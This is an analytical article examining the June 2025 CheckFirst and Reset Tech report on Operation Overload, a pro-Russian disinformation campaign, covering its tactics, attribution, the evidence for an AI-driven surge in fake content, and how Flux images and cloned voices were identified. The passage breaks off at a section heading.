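# The June 2025 CheckFirst and Reset Tech report on Operation Overload and its use of AI

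## What is Operation Overload, and what did the June 2025 report study?

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian influence operation, a coordinated effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Since 2023 its operators have produced fake news videos, doctored photographs and false articles, many of them carrying the stolen logos of Western media. They email these fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and ask whether they are real. Most of the material disparages Ukraine or the governments that support it. The campaign has continued despite being exposed. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer and Smirnova, 2026), written for the German research centre CeMAS, counted 141 different videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026 that very probably came from the operation.

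In June 2025 CheckFirst, a Finnish software company that studies online manipulation, and Reset Tech, a London-based nonprofit, published a report on the campaign. Its main claim, according to CheckFirst's introductory page, *Operation Overload*, is that the volume and complexity of the fakes had surged since September 2024 and that the operators were making more and more of them with AI. That July, the magazine WIRED linked the surge to AI more directly in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, which Reader Supported News reposted, reporting that free AI tools had fuelled a "content explosion".

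The report was the third in a series, after a long first study in June 2024 and a short update that September. Aleksandra Atanasova, who leads open-source investigations at Reset Tech, and Guillaume Kuster, chief executive of CheckFirst, co-wrote both 2024 reports. They also presented the 2025 findings in a webinar for EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation.

The campaign has three names. In January 2024, Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group of volunteers who track Russian bot accounts, and the news agency AFP described the part of it they had found on X and called it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. Microsoft tracks it as Storm-1679 and used that name in reports on the Paris Olympics and the US presidential election (Recorded Future, 2024). Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) introduced the third name in *Operation Overload*, the first report of the series,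 because they wanted one that covered both the public posts and the emails that fact-checkers were receiving with links to the same fakes. The oldest email they saw dates from August 2023.

### From Telegram to the inbox

Atanasova and colleagues describe a fixed sequence for each false story. The operators first post a set of fakes on Russian-language Telegram channels. The fakes then appear on Kremlin-aligned websites, including the Pravda network, a group of sites that spread Russian propaganda in many languages. Posts on X follow, and the emails come last, pointing back to everything posted before.

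VIGINUM, the French agency against foreign digital interference, timed the X stage in *Matriochka* (2024). It found that two or three accounts post the fake within minutes of each other. Between 30 and 45 minutes later, two or three other accounts begin sharing those posts in replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers, on average one reply every 45 seconds, for several hours. VIGINUM thought people were probably doing this by hand, because they made mistakes that a script would be unlikely to make, such as pasting in a colleague's text or tagging the wrong account. In February 2024, one account posted a fake film poster about President Zelenskyy that supposedly came from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Within hours, a second account had written 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations.

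The emails look like letters from concerned citizens. Nearly all come from Gmail accounts whose names consist of a first name, surname and number. The subject line is something like "Please check", and the text is a sentence or two followed by links, mostly to Telegram. Different organisations received identical messages. The messages arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped over the Ascension Day weekend in May 2024, which suggests that they were sent by people working office hours rather than by worried readers. A contact list that CheckFirst later obtained held 245 addresses. *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster, 2024) reports that about 11% belonged to named individuals and the rest were general inboxes.

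The researchers coined the term "content amalgamation" for the operators' practice of telling one false story through several formats and platforms so that it looks widely reported. The September 2024 update gives an example that followed the crash of an F-16 fighter jet in Ukraine on 26 August 2024. A week after the crash, the campaign's targets received a doctored photograph of street graffiti that showed a smoking F-16. They also received screenshots of Instagram stories in which Fox News, CNN and the New York Post seemed to be covering the graffiti. The fake stories credited a real street artist, OSGEMEOS, and carried the line "Is this what we pay for?"

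A journalist who doubts the photograph therefore finds items that appear to come from three well-known outlets and to confirm it, but the same operation made all four. To debunk the story properly, the journalist has to check the wall, the artist and three Instagram accounts. The crash was real, which makes the rest of the story easier to believe.

### Why the operators write to fact-checkers

The researchers give two reasons why the campaign reports itself to fact-checkers, whose job is to expose disinformation. Checking the fakes takes time that fact-checkers would otherwise spend on more important falsehoods, and a published debunk spreads the claim to readers who would never have seen it on Telegram.

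There is decent evidence that the first of these works. Atanasova and colleagues took a sample of about 50 fakes and found 250 articles on them by fact-checkers and by media reporting on the debunks. Many organisations repeated each other's work. The New Arab identified two cases where the campaign disrupted fact-checking outlets. VIGINUM observed that outlets that responded then received many more requests.

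VIGINUM also judged that the operation mainly aimed to discredit fact-checkers and Western media, and that finding an audience was secondary. A fake mural that the operators pushed to 162 X accounts in April 2024 had only 720 views eight days later. The agency suspected that the fakes were first made for Russian speakers and then reused in the West at little cost. If so, the operators would lose little when most of their requests are ignored.

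The researchers base the second reason on an exchange from February 2024. A journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the emails with comments on the stories in it. The sender replied from the same Gmail address, expressing respect for CORRECTIV's assessment and asking whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". Atanasova and colleagues take this as proof that the operators want coverage even when it debunks their stories. Their reading is the most natural one, because the account belonged to a coordinated campaign. But one message seems too little to prove it, since a sincere reader might also want a fact-check to spread widely.

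Doppelgänger, a related campaign that used copies of well-known news websites, offers some support. One of the main actors behind it is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that the United States, the European Union and Britain have sanctioned for information warfare. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation by the Russian outlet The Insider, draws on hacked correspondence between the agency and Russia's Presidential Administration. Agency staff put reposts of a false story that Zelenskyy owned a yacht, and the efforts to debunk it, in a single folder meant for the administration. This agency, at least, seems to have counted a debunk as a result worth showing to its client. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), which draws on more than 3,000 leaked documents, similarly found that the agency had exploited its opponents' countermeasures to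 strengthen its own position.

### Who runs it

The evidence that the operators work from Russia is fairly good. The evidence on who employs them is a good deal thinner.

The strongest evidence of a Russian origin is a record, in the same dataset as the contact list, showing that someone accessed one of the sending accounts from a residential Russian IP address in August 2024, when the emails went out. This is technical evidence about the sending of the emails, but it covers only one account, and people can route their traffic through home connections in other countries. The September 2024 update does not explain where the dataset came from, although the researchers checked it against emails they already held. In announcing the update, CheckFirst (2024), in *Operation Overload*, wrote that the findings "confirm that the operation is based in Russia". The update's conclusion that the campaign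 is "likely originating from Russia" fits the evidence better.

A second lead comes from QR codes in some of the campaign's posts on X. The codes imitated VIGINUM's visual style and took users through a page of advertisements to VIGINUM's real website. The account that hosted them had the contact card of an employee of Otri, a Russian marketing agency. Atanasova and colleagues think that a person connected to Otri probably created the codes as early as 2022, about a year before the first known emails, so the account may have first been used for something else. The finding adds to the case for a Russian origin, but it does not establish that Otri as a company worked on the campaign. An email from February 2024 also points to a Russian origin, because CORRECTIV received it partly in Russian while other organisations received the same text in English.

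The evidence linking Operation Overload to the Social Design Agency is circumstantial. Meyer reports that two earlier studies presume a connection to the agency and its partner company Struktura. One is Pamment and Tsurtsumia's work, published by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, and the other is *Operation Overload*, a 2026 Clemson University report by Fecher, Warren and colleagues. The presumed connection is based on overlaps with Doppelgänger in tactics and distribution networks, and on one Telegram channel that regularly posts Overload's fakes. The channel appears in leaked material from a body called "Centre S", which leaked Social Design Agency documents mention in connection with disinformation work for the Presidential Administration.

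VIGINUM had noticed the same channel in 2024. It had also noticed that Doppelgänger had earlier published fake news videos very similar to Overload's, including one from March 2023 with the logo of the newspaper Le Figaro. But the agency wrote that no technical evidence yet tied the campaign to whoever was making the fakes. It added that the people who run such channels may take money for political posts. A channel that appears in two campaigns may simply have sold space to both.

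Clemson's researchers have since taken a firmer position. In May 2026 they linked the hijacking of hundreds of accounts on the social network Bluesky to the Social Design Agency and identified the campaign as Matryoshka, according to the AFP story *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (Arab News, 2026). The story doesn't include the technical basis for their conclusion.

The Insider's investigation of October 2026 only slightly strengthens the case that Overload and Doppelgänger had a common client. The correspondence that Lyndell quotes concerns what the agency's staff called the "Doppelgänger group". It includes an assignment from early June 2024 for material to discredit the Paris Olympics, including guides to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections. Overload was promoting the same fears in the same months with fake reports of bedbugs and planned attacks.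 But Russian propagandists of every kind had reason to attack those Games, and the assignment does not mention Overload's channels or email accounts.

Organizations differ in how firmly they link the campaign to Russia. Meyer notes that Microsoft calls Storm-1679 a Russian influence actor, while VIGINUM and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, use the weaker term "pro-Russian". VIGINUM did conclude in 2024 that the campaign met the criteria for foreign digital interference, which require a foreign actor to be involved but not named. The published evidence seems to support describing the campaign as run from Russia, possibly by the Social Design Agency.

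### What the researchers collected

The first report covered more than 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024, and people seem to have made most of them with ordinary editing tools. The videos the researchers analyzed consisted of old YouTube footage. Hannes Mareen, an image forensics researcher at Ghent University, examined 53 photographs of graffiti and found signs of forgery in 42, though the signs were weak in ten of them. Mareen guessed that a designer had drawn the murals in graphics software and laid them over photographs of real walls. AI seemed unlikely because image generators then struggled with lettering and consistent perspective.

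By the September 2024 update, the operators had added fake TikTok videos and newspaper covers. They had also promoted "Olympics Has Fallen", a series of false documentaries with AI-generated content and cloned voices, including Elon Musk's. So the campaign was already using AI before the period the third report covers.

In that period, which begins in September 2024, CheckFirst and Reset Tech recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 unique pieces of falsified content, which misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The fakes mainly targeted elections and politics in Ukraine, France and Germany, and more recently in Poland and Moldova.

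The researchers followed the material across Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok. Telegram remained the hub. On X, the operators now hired outside networks to spread their posts, and on Bluesky they ran fake media personas. Fecher and colleagues, who studied the Bluesky activity in January and February 2025, found accounts in the names of political candidates and university staff who had not yet joined the site. TikTok was the newest addition. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, dates the campaign's arrival there to late May 2025, so the June report can have covered only its first weeks on the platform.

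The 700 emails are the ones the researchers obtained, which they believe are a small fraction of those the operators sent. The count of nearly 600 fakes measures how much the operators produced, because it includes each distinct video, image, false article or QR code only once, however many times they posted it.

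## How much did output grow, and did AI cause it?

The researchers base their claim of a surge on finding 230 unique pieces of content from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025, according to the WIRED article that Reader Supported News reposted. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367. Output probably at least doubled, but much of the increase appears to have come before September 2024, when the operators were still experimenting with AI. AI is therefore a better explanation for how the campaign sustained its higher output than for the initial increase.

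### From totals to monthly rates

The later period is shorter, so the totals understate the increase. The 230 pieces in the earlier twelve months average about 19 a month. September to May is nine months, which gives about 65 a month, or 3.4 times as many. WIRED describes the later period as eight months, which would make the rate 73 a month. Eight months would be right if the researchers started counting after publishing their update on 12 September 2024 and stopped in mid-May.

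Output of both videos and other content grew. Other content, including pictures, QR codes and fake websites, rose from 80 pieces in the earlier period to 220 in the later one. Monthly output grew by a factor of about 3.3 for videos and about 3.7 for everything else. Videos made up nearly two thirds of the output in both periods, so the operators seem to have expanded production across all formats.

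Because of content amalgamation, though, one story can count as several pieces of content. The graffiti story about the crashed F-16 would count as at least four. Atanasova told WIRED that the range of formats had surprised her, and that the operators had "diversified their palette". If they were making more versions of each story, the number of stories may have grown less than the number of pieces.

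### When the rise began

The baseline of 230 is puzzling because Atanasova and colleagues had already collected more than 250 pieces for their June 2024 report, which covered a shorter period, August 2023 to April 2024. They may have later removed duplicates or applied a stricter definition. The video count has a similar problem. The June 2024 report covered more than 150 videos from July 2023 to April 2024, while WIRED gives 150 for June 2023 to July 2024. It looks as if someone attached the old count to a longer period. If so, the baseline includes few or no videos from its last months, and its monthly video rate is too low.

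The June 2024 figures give a higher baseline of about 28 pieces and 15 videos a month. Against that baseline, total output grew by a factor of 2.3 and videos by a factor of 2.7, which is still a large increase.

The gap between the two periods, July and August 2024, matters more. In their September 2024 update, Atanasova and colleagues reported more than 200 pieces posted between June and August on just two Telegram channels. That is about 67 a month, roughly the rate that the June 2025 report treats as a surge.

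| Period | Pieces | Per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to April 2024 | over 250 | 28 | June 2024 report |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 230 | 19 | Baseline in the June 2025 report |
| June to August 2024 | over 200 | 67 | Two Telegram channels, September 2024 update |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | 587 | 65 | June 2025 report |

More than half of the material from the summer of 2024 attacked the Paris Olympics. The simplest explanation is that the operators stepped up production for the Games, then moved on to other targets and never returned to their earlier pace. By early September the researchers had counted 22 pieces about the coming US presidential election.

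The summer figure may include some fakes twice, because the two channels could have posted the same ones and the update does not mention removing duplicates. Even if a third of the posts were duplicates, the rate would be about 45 a month, well above either baseline.

Better collection could also have raised the later count. The researchers assembled much of the 2023–24 record after the fact, gathering emails from the targeted organisations in March and April 2024, when they could no longer find those from the previous November and December. On X, they obtained complete activity data for only 35 of the 100 accounts identified. They wrote that the report was not exhaustive. By September 2024, they knew the operation's main channels and usual formats and had a copy of its contact list, so they could collect new fakes as they appeared.

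Counting each fake once limits this effect. But the researchers also had more than three times as many emails to work from, over 700 compared with 221. Each email typically linked to several posts, which must have led them to fakes they would have missed before.

Collection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, however. In the summer of 2024, two channels alone yielded more than twice as many pieces a month as the researchers had found across all their sources in 2023–24. ISD, which reviewed more than 200 of the operation's X accounts and dozens more on Bluesky and TikTok, also found that it had "expanded and streamlined its efforts" in the second quarter of 2025. EU DisinfoLab's notice for its webinar on the report mentioned "record numbers on all metrics", but this is weaker evidence because the speakers were Atanasova and Kuster themselves.

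### The 170,000 emails

WIRED reports that the operators sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients after September 2024. The researchers recorded over 700 emails, and the 170,000 figure is an extrapolation.

According to a footnote in the September 2024 update, the researchers reached their earlier estimate of 71,000 emails for January to September 2024 by multiplying the number of emails CheckFirst itself had received by the number of addresses on the operators' contact list. The list held 245 addresses, so CheckFirst must have received about 290 emails. Multiplying 700 by 245 gives 171,500, which is so close to the 2025 figure that the researchers almost certainly used the same method again.

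The method assumes that every address on the list received every message. The identical emails in the first study offer some support for this.

But that study also gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Its 221 emails, which went back to August 2023, came from 20 organisations, an average of about 11 each. CheckFirst alone received about 290 in roughly the first eight months of 2024. The gap does not disprove the assumption, because the other organisations may have deleted most of their emails or passed on only a few examples. But a typical address may have received far fewer emails than CheckFirst did.

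CheckFirst may well have been an unusual target, because it had exposed the operation and the operators knew it well enough to impersonate it. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), by the security company Recorded Future, lists CheckFirst among the impersonated organisations. The contact list may also have changed after the researchers obtained it. And if the 700 emails came from several organisations' inboxes, the multiplication would count the same mailing more than once. The 170,000 figure is therefore best read as an upper limit, as WIRED's "up to" indicates. The September 2024 update was less careful in its conclusion, which referred to "over 71,000 emails received" as though this were a count.

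The estimated growth in emails is more reliable than the totals, because both estimates appear to use the same multiplier. If the 700 are comparable with the earlier 290, the monthly number slightly more than doubled, from about 36 to about 78. This rise also seems to have started before September 2024. According to the update, email volume increased significantly over the preceding three months, with a surge from late July to early August. In SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE*, an article on how the campaign affected fact-checkers in Southeast Europe, Darvin Murić of the Montenegrin outlet Raskrinkavanje recalled a marked increase in mid-2024.

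SEECheck found that fact-checkers in the region had become better at recognising and ignoring the emails, so more emails did not necessarily mean more work for recipients.

### The case that AI drove the increase

WIRED's article makes the strongest causal claim, reporting that the researchers said free consumer AI tools had driven the spike. The passages it quotes from the report are more cautious, describing a shift towards "faster, more scalable content creation methods" without ruling out other reasons for the growth. On the report's landing page, Atanasova and colleagues call the increasing use of AI "a sign of the adaptation of operatives to a wider available toolset". That would also fit an operation that was expanding for other reasons and adopted new tools as it grew.

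There is a reasonable case that AI caused the growth. According to the researchers, AI helped make most of the 587 pieces, including most of the videos. The 2023–24 fakes seem to have been made mostly by hand. For a typical video then, the operators had to find footage, add music and subtitles, and invent quotations for real people.

AI tools shorten several of these steps. Voice cloning lets the operators put new speech over existing footage. An image generator produces a picture from a written description, without a designer. Once a story exists, another version in a different language or format takes little extra work, and each version adds one to the count. Tactics such as content amalgamation would benefit from this.

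How much of the growth AI could explain depends on how large that majority was. If the operators had kept making fakes without AI at the old rate of 19 a month, they would have produced about 170 over nine months. AI would then have to account for the other 415 or so, about 71% of the total, to explain the whole increase. With the higher baseline of 28 a month, AI's share would have to be about 57%. If the true share was only just over half, the number of fakes made without AI must have grown too. Even a very high share would not show that AI caused the growth, because the operators may have used AI for fakes they would otherwise have made by hand.

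Some sources also group AI-generated material with material edited in other ways. The landing page describes the material as "often AI-generated or deceptively edited". *AI-Powered Propaganda*, a study of the material sent to the counter-disinformation group Debunk, drew on 106 images and classed about 83% of the media as manipulated. That percentage doesn't measure AI use, because people can also manipulate images with ordinary editing software.

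### Reasons to doubt a simple causal story

Timing is the main difficulty with attributing the increase to AI. If the campaign was already producing about 67 pieces a month in the summer of 2024, AI can have caused the increase only if the operators relied on it heavily by then. The evidence suggests that they were using it, but not that they relied on it heavily.

Some uses of AI began before the summer. The June 2024 report noted that many of the newly created X accounts spreading the fakes had AI-generated faces as profile pictures. The September 2024 update also described the cloned Elon Musk voice in "Olympics Has Fallen" and a fake TikTok video, supposedly from the BBC, with AI-generated scenes of chaos at the Games.

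That October, however, Recorded Future still described the operation's use of AI voiceovers and imagery as "exploratory". Its analysts had heard AI voiceovers in some of the videos, mainly those impersonating USA Today and those in Ukrainian. About 80% of the summer's Telegram material consisted of branded videos, fake Instagram stories, doctored graffiti and fabricated articles, all formats that the operators had been producing since 2023. Some of those videos may have had AI narration, but the operators had already made all four formats without it.

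The operators already relied on free software and other people's footage, and generative AI extended that way of working. The June 2024 report found that they had made a few videos with Wibbitz, a free video editor, and had forgotten to remove its watermark.

The estimated volume of emails roughly doubled, although the researchers told WIRED that the operators had not used AI to write them. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian outlet Raskrikavanje described the messages to SEECheck as "a pretty stereotypical bot job", with the same strong words and a body full of links. So part of the operation grew without AI-written text. The operators may have had more staff, more money or better automation, but the growth in emails could also have followed the growth in content, since they had more fakes to promote and sending another formulaic email takes almost no effort.

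There are other signs of a well-funded operation. Recorded Future judged that producing the fakes probably required substantial resources and people skilled in public relations, marketing, programming and content creation, plus staff to follow the news and run the email campaign. It also thought the operators were probably paying outside companies for automated accounts to promote their posts. A larger budget could have paid for both more content and more promotion, with or without AI.

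AI probably helped the operators keep up a high rate of production and use a wider range of formats. The published totals are not enough to separate its effect from that of extra people or money. Separate monthly counts of AI-made and other fakes would be a much better test, particularly if they covered the summer of 2024.

### Other campaigns and later counts

Other influence operations show a similar pattern. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined nine campaigns, including Operation Overload, for the network analysis company Graphika. They found that AI-enabled campaigns had become faster and larger, but the quality of the material remained low.

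AI's role in mass production is easier to see for some of the nine. The operators of CopyCop, a Russia-linked network, use large language models to rewrite and translate news articles, and have sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text. They set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, had produced more than 4,500 videos with AI-generated voiceovers by 2023.

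The section on Overload describes poor AI voiceovers and AI-enhanced videos of European officials but gives no new count of the campaign's output. It therefore supports the idea that AI can increase output, but it does not independently confirm that AI did so here.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy disagree with earlier assessments of the quality. Recorded Future had written of "high production quality", and the June 2025 report described the campaign's propaganda tactics as "increasingly sophisticated". The groups may partly have been judging different things, since a campaign can coordinate many formats and platforms skilfully even when each fake is crude. Crudeness is also not a reliable sign of AI, because some of the 2023–24 videos were already hastily made. In one, the operators had inserted a few fake screenshots into a genuine Deutsche Welle video about farmers' protests.

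The most recent count suggests that the campaign has not slowed down. For CeMAS, Meyer and Smirnova counted 141 German election videos in the summer of 2026, or about 70 a month. CheckFirst and Reset Tech had found about 41 a month on all subjects in 2024–25. The difference shouldn't be read as a growth rate, because different researchers collected the two sets and the German figure comes from the run-up to elections, when the operators had most reason to concentrate on Germany. But the CeMAS count covers only that one subject, so the campaign's total video output that summer was presumably higher.

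## How were the AI images and voices made, and how certain is the identification?

The operators very probably made some of their pictures with an AI image generator, and Flux is the most likely candidate. They made many of their videos by adding cloned voices to real footage. The evidence for the voices is firmer in one respect, because investigators can sometimes find the original recording and compare it with the video. The identification of Flux depends mostly on a commercial classifier's score, which is easy to misread.

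### The riot pictures

Some of the campaign's fake images claimed to show Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. According to the WIRED article that Reader Supported News reposted, the researchers ran a number of the fakes through SightEngine, a commercial image analysis tool, and found a 99% likelihood that they were made with Flux, a family of text-to-image models from the German company Black Forest Labs. The researchers generally had trouble identifying the campaign's tools, and Flux is the only one the article names. It does not report how many images they tested or how many scored lower.

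The researchers then tried to make similar pictures themselves. They gave Flux prompts with discriminatory wording, such as "angry Muslim men", and got images that closely matched the look of those in the campaign.

Developers train a text-to-image model by adding random noise to captioned photographs and teaching the model to remove it. In the process, the model learns which shapes and colours tend to go with which words. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, using the user's prompt to guide each step. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025), which studied AI-generated hate imagery in India, describes the result as a new image built from patterns in billions of training photos.

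A short prompt can produce a complete scene that fits a stereotype. If someone types three words about angry men, the model adds faces, clothes and a background based on what usually accompanied such words in its training data.

Flux is also cheap. Higher Ground Labs' *Using FLUX for Campaign Images* (2024), a guide for political campaigns, put the price at about five cents an image on the hosting service Replicate, with no subscription. At that price, generating 220 pictures, one for each of the campaign's non-video fakes in the later period, would cost $11. Even if the operators threw away 19 attempts for every picture they kept, the total would be only $220.

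The guide also rated Flux far better than other tools at rendering text, so by late 2024 the lettering in the campaign's fake graffiti was a much weaker reason to doubt that AI had made it.

### What a 99% score means

Image generators leave slight regularities in their pictures that people can't normally see. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a paper on the risks of newer image generators, describes a research tool called DE-FAKE that uses these "fingerprints" to separate synthetic images from real ones and to attribute the synthetic ones to a particular model. Developers typically train such a classifier on many images whose origin they know. It then gives a new image a score for each source it has learned to recognise.

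A classifier can only identify generators it was trained to recognize, so a picture from an unfamiliar model may get a high score for whichever familiar one it most resembles. Developers have to keep retraining the classifier as new models appear. Black Forest Labs had moved on to a new family, FLUX.2, by the time it published *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Resizing and compression, which pictures on social media often go through, can also disturb the fine detail that a classifier depends on.

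The score reflects how closely a picture matches what the classifier has learned about Flux. If its developers have calibrated it well, 99 out of 100 images with a score of 99% will be from Flux, but only in a collection similar to the one used for calibration. In other collections, a high score can be wrong. In 2026, social media users shared a result from Hive, another commercial detector, that gave a 96.9% probability that an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café was AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) attributes the error to a filter or light edit that had slightly blurred the background.

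The chance that an identification is correct also depends on how common Flux images are among the pictures tested. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of Flux images and wrongly flags 2% of all others. These rates are hypothetical and are not SightEngine's. The table shows the results for 2,000 pictures.

| Flux's share of the pictures | Flux images | Flux images flagged | Other images flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
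|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 600 | 570 | 28 | 95% |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 38 | 71% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, but the second row has fewer Flux images for it to find and far more other images that it could mistake for Flux.

The researchers had more than one high-scoring image, which strengthens the identification, but the classifier's errors on similar images probably aren't independent. If they were, and two pictures certainly came from the same generator, two flags would raise the 71% to about 99%. However, if the classifier misattributes one picture from a different generator, it could easily misattribute a second in the same style, so ten similar riot scenes may be little stronger evidence than one.

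### Testing SightEngine

Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that tracks online disinformation, tested whether five detectors could distinguish real pictures from AI-made or AI-altered ones. That is a simpler task than identifying which generator made a picture. The most useful test would measure how often SightEngine names the right generator.

NewsGuard tested the free or cheapest versions of five detection tools, including SightEngine, on 15 authentic photographs connected with the US–Iran war. SightEngine correctly classed all 15 as real. NewsGuard then used AI to change what the photographs showed, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship. SightEngine detected only five of the 15 altered pictures, the worst result of the five tools. Its founder, David Lissmyr, told NewsGuard that the basic model is designed to flag images that are fully AI-generated or heavily edited,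 and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits.

This is mildly reassuring about the riot pictures. SightEngine seems to err on the side of calling pictures real, so a score of 99% is probably not a false alarm about a real photograph. But the test used only 15 photographs, and a detector that wrongly flagged one real photograph in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. The test also took place a year after the report, possibly on a different version of the tool, and it does not show whether SightEngine confuses Flux with other generators.

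If the researchers used SightEngine to count the campaign's AI-made images, the low detection rate for altered photographs makes an undercount more likely than an overcount.

Re-creating the pictures shows, as the classifier can't, that Flux was able to produce such images and that its safeguards did not stop the researchers from making them. It does not show that the operators used Flux, because another generator might produce much the same look from the same prompts. It also does not show what prompts the operators used. A stronger test would give several generators identical prompts and ask people who did not know which generator had made each image to pick the closest match.

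Together, the score and the re-creation make Flux a probable source of the pictures tested. Metadata about how the files were made could have shown whether Flux produced them, but the images Atanasova's team reviewed had none.

Even knowing for certain that the operators used Flux would reveal little about how they got access to it. Higher Ground Labs listed Replicate, Fal and Mystic as services that offered Flux, and for part of 2024 people could also use it through Grok, the chatbot on X. Black Forest Labs had also released versions that users could run on their own computers. Identifying the model therefore doesn't give investigators an account or a payment to trace. It also can't show whether the operators used a standard version or a modified one, although Atanasova told WIRED that the campaign did not appear to be using custom tools.

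### Can people tell?

A classifier matters more because readers are very bad at spotting some Flux images themselves. In *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025), Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 50 pictures to 104 German-speaking adults. Half were real photographs, and the rest came from five image models, with five pictures from each. Participants recognised 87% of the images from Kolors as AI-made, 74% of those from FLUX.1-schnell, and 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, another Flux model.

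Participants mistook the FLUX.1-dev images for photographs 71% of the time, while they recognised actual photographs as real only about 59% of the time. They were fairly confident in their answers on the FLUX.1-dev images, averaging 65 out of 100.

The 29% figure, though, comes from only five images that the researchers selected. All the pictures in the study showed landscapes, buildings or interiors without people. A riot scene contains many faces and hands, which image models have often got wrong, so the campaign's pictures may well have been easier to spot. Neither SightEngine nor WIRED's article specifies which version of Flux the operators would have used.

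### How many of the emailed images were AI-made?

Debunk's study, *AI-Powered Propaganda*, provides a partial outside check on the June 2025 report. It examined 106 images from 339 emails that the campaign had sent to Debunk. The analysts uploaded the images to MAAM, a media analysis platform that runs several detection algorithms, and judged 34% of them (about 36) to be wholly or partly AI-generated. These included graffiti mocking President Macron and a picture of JD Vance as a DJ at a party.

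When MAAM labelled an image "Uncertain", Debunk's analysts counted it as "likely AI-generated" if the estimated probability was at least 55%. One such image, which scored 68%, showed graffiti of a fly swatter, representing the United States, decapitating Zelenskyy. The supposed artist had never made the work, so the graffiti was fake, but this doesn't establish that AI was used, because a designer with ordinary software could also have made the image.

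The operators were still using ordinary editing. Debunk found a picture of graffiti reading "UKROTTEN" that scored below 50% for AI, while a forensic tool showed that the lettering had been digitally added to a photograph of a real building. The first report described a similar method for the murals of 2023–24. Two other pictures of Vance were visibly edited, with no sign of AI.

Debunk's figure of 34% is compatible with the June 2025 report's claim that AI helped to make most of the material, but does not directly support it. Many of Debunk's images were screenshots of videos. If only the voice in a video was cloned, a frame from it is still an authentic picture of a real person, and an image detector would find nothing wrong with it. Debunk also published its analysis in February 2025, so it could not cover the last months of the report's period, when the operators may have used AI more.

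Debunk's figure also gives a rough idea of how common Flux images might be. If Flux had made nearly all of the AI-generated pictures in the emails, it would account for about a third of all the pictures, close to the first row of the table. If it had made one in seven of the AI-generated pictures, it would account for about 5% of the total, as in the second row. The researchers presumably gave SightEngine pictures that already looked artificial, which would make Flux more common among them, but it is difficult to say how much more without knowing how they chose the images.

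### Cloned voices over real footage

For many of the videos, the operators took a real clip of someone speaking, kept the footage, and replaced or extended the sound. Voice-cloning software learns the characteristics of a voice, such as its pitch and rhythm, from a recording and can then generate speech from any text in that voice. A single video on a university's website or YouTube channel can supply both the footage and the voice sample.

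WIRED's most detailed example is a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer and researcher at the University of Montpellier in France. The campaign posted the video on X in February 2025. In it, Bourdon seemed to encourage Germans to join mass riots and to vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) in that month's federal election. The footage came from a video on the university's official YouTube channel in which Bourdon talks about winning a social science prize.

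The original video makes this case much more certain than the identification of Flux, because anyone can compare the two versions and hear different words over the same footage, without relying on a probability score. The comparison proves that someone replaced the speech, but not that AI produced the new voice. AI is more likely than a human mimic, because the campaign imitated many people in several languages, and hiring mimics for all of them would be much harder than using publicly available software.

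The software the operators used to make the voices is unknown. Atanasova told WIRED that they were using voice generators accessible to everyone, which is plausible because ordinary commercial products can produce such voices. The researchers have not publicly linked the voices to a specific product, though they did link the images to Flux.

Bourdon's video was part of a larger effort. Less than two weeks before the German election, ISD reported that a network of roughly 50 accounts on X was posting videos that seemed to come from academics, police forces and media outlets. The videos, some with AI-generated audio, spread false claims about German politicians and terrorist threats to the election. The network shared traits with Operation Overload.

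### Why the operators chose academics

ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) has the best figures on whom the campaign impersonated. It examined 135 pieces of content posted on X between January and March 2025. The operators impersonated 81 organisations by using their logos or the manipulated voices of people connected with them. More than three quarters of these were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies. Deutsche Welle appeared most often, with its branding in 15 videos.

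Roughly 40% of the videos combined what looked like real footage with AI-generated audio. The operators cloned academics about four times as often as people from other sectors. ISD's explanation, which seems right, is that viewers regard academics as experts but generally do not recognise them. Most people know how a president or a famous actor sounds, and journalists would quickly notice a speech by either. Hardly anyone outside Montpellier would know Bourdon's voice, but the university's name still gives the words some authority.

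A false quotation can also do more damage to an academic than to a politician, who has a press office and is used to issuing denials. ISD found academics' voices cloned to praise terrorists, criticise vaccines and attack politicians, and warned that the academics could face threats or trouble at work.

ISD's 40% figure is lower than WIRED's reporting would suggest, which said AI featured in most of the campaign's videos, but again the two are compatible because ISD counted only one technique in three months of posts on one platform. Its figure excludes videos in which an AI voice that doesn't imitate any particular person reads a script over stock footage. The percentages are approximate because ISD found its sample by searching for topics and countries that Russian operations often target, and X had removed some posts before the analysts could record them.

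### The move back to media brands

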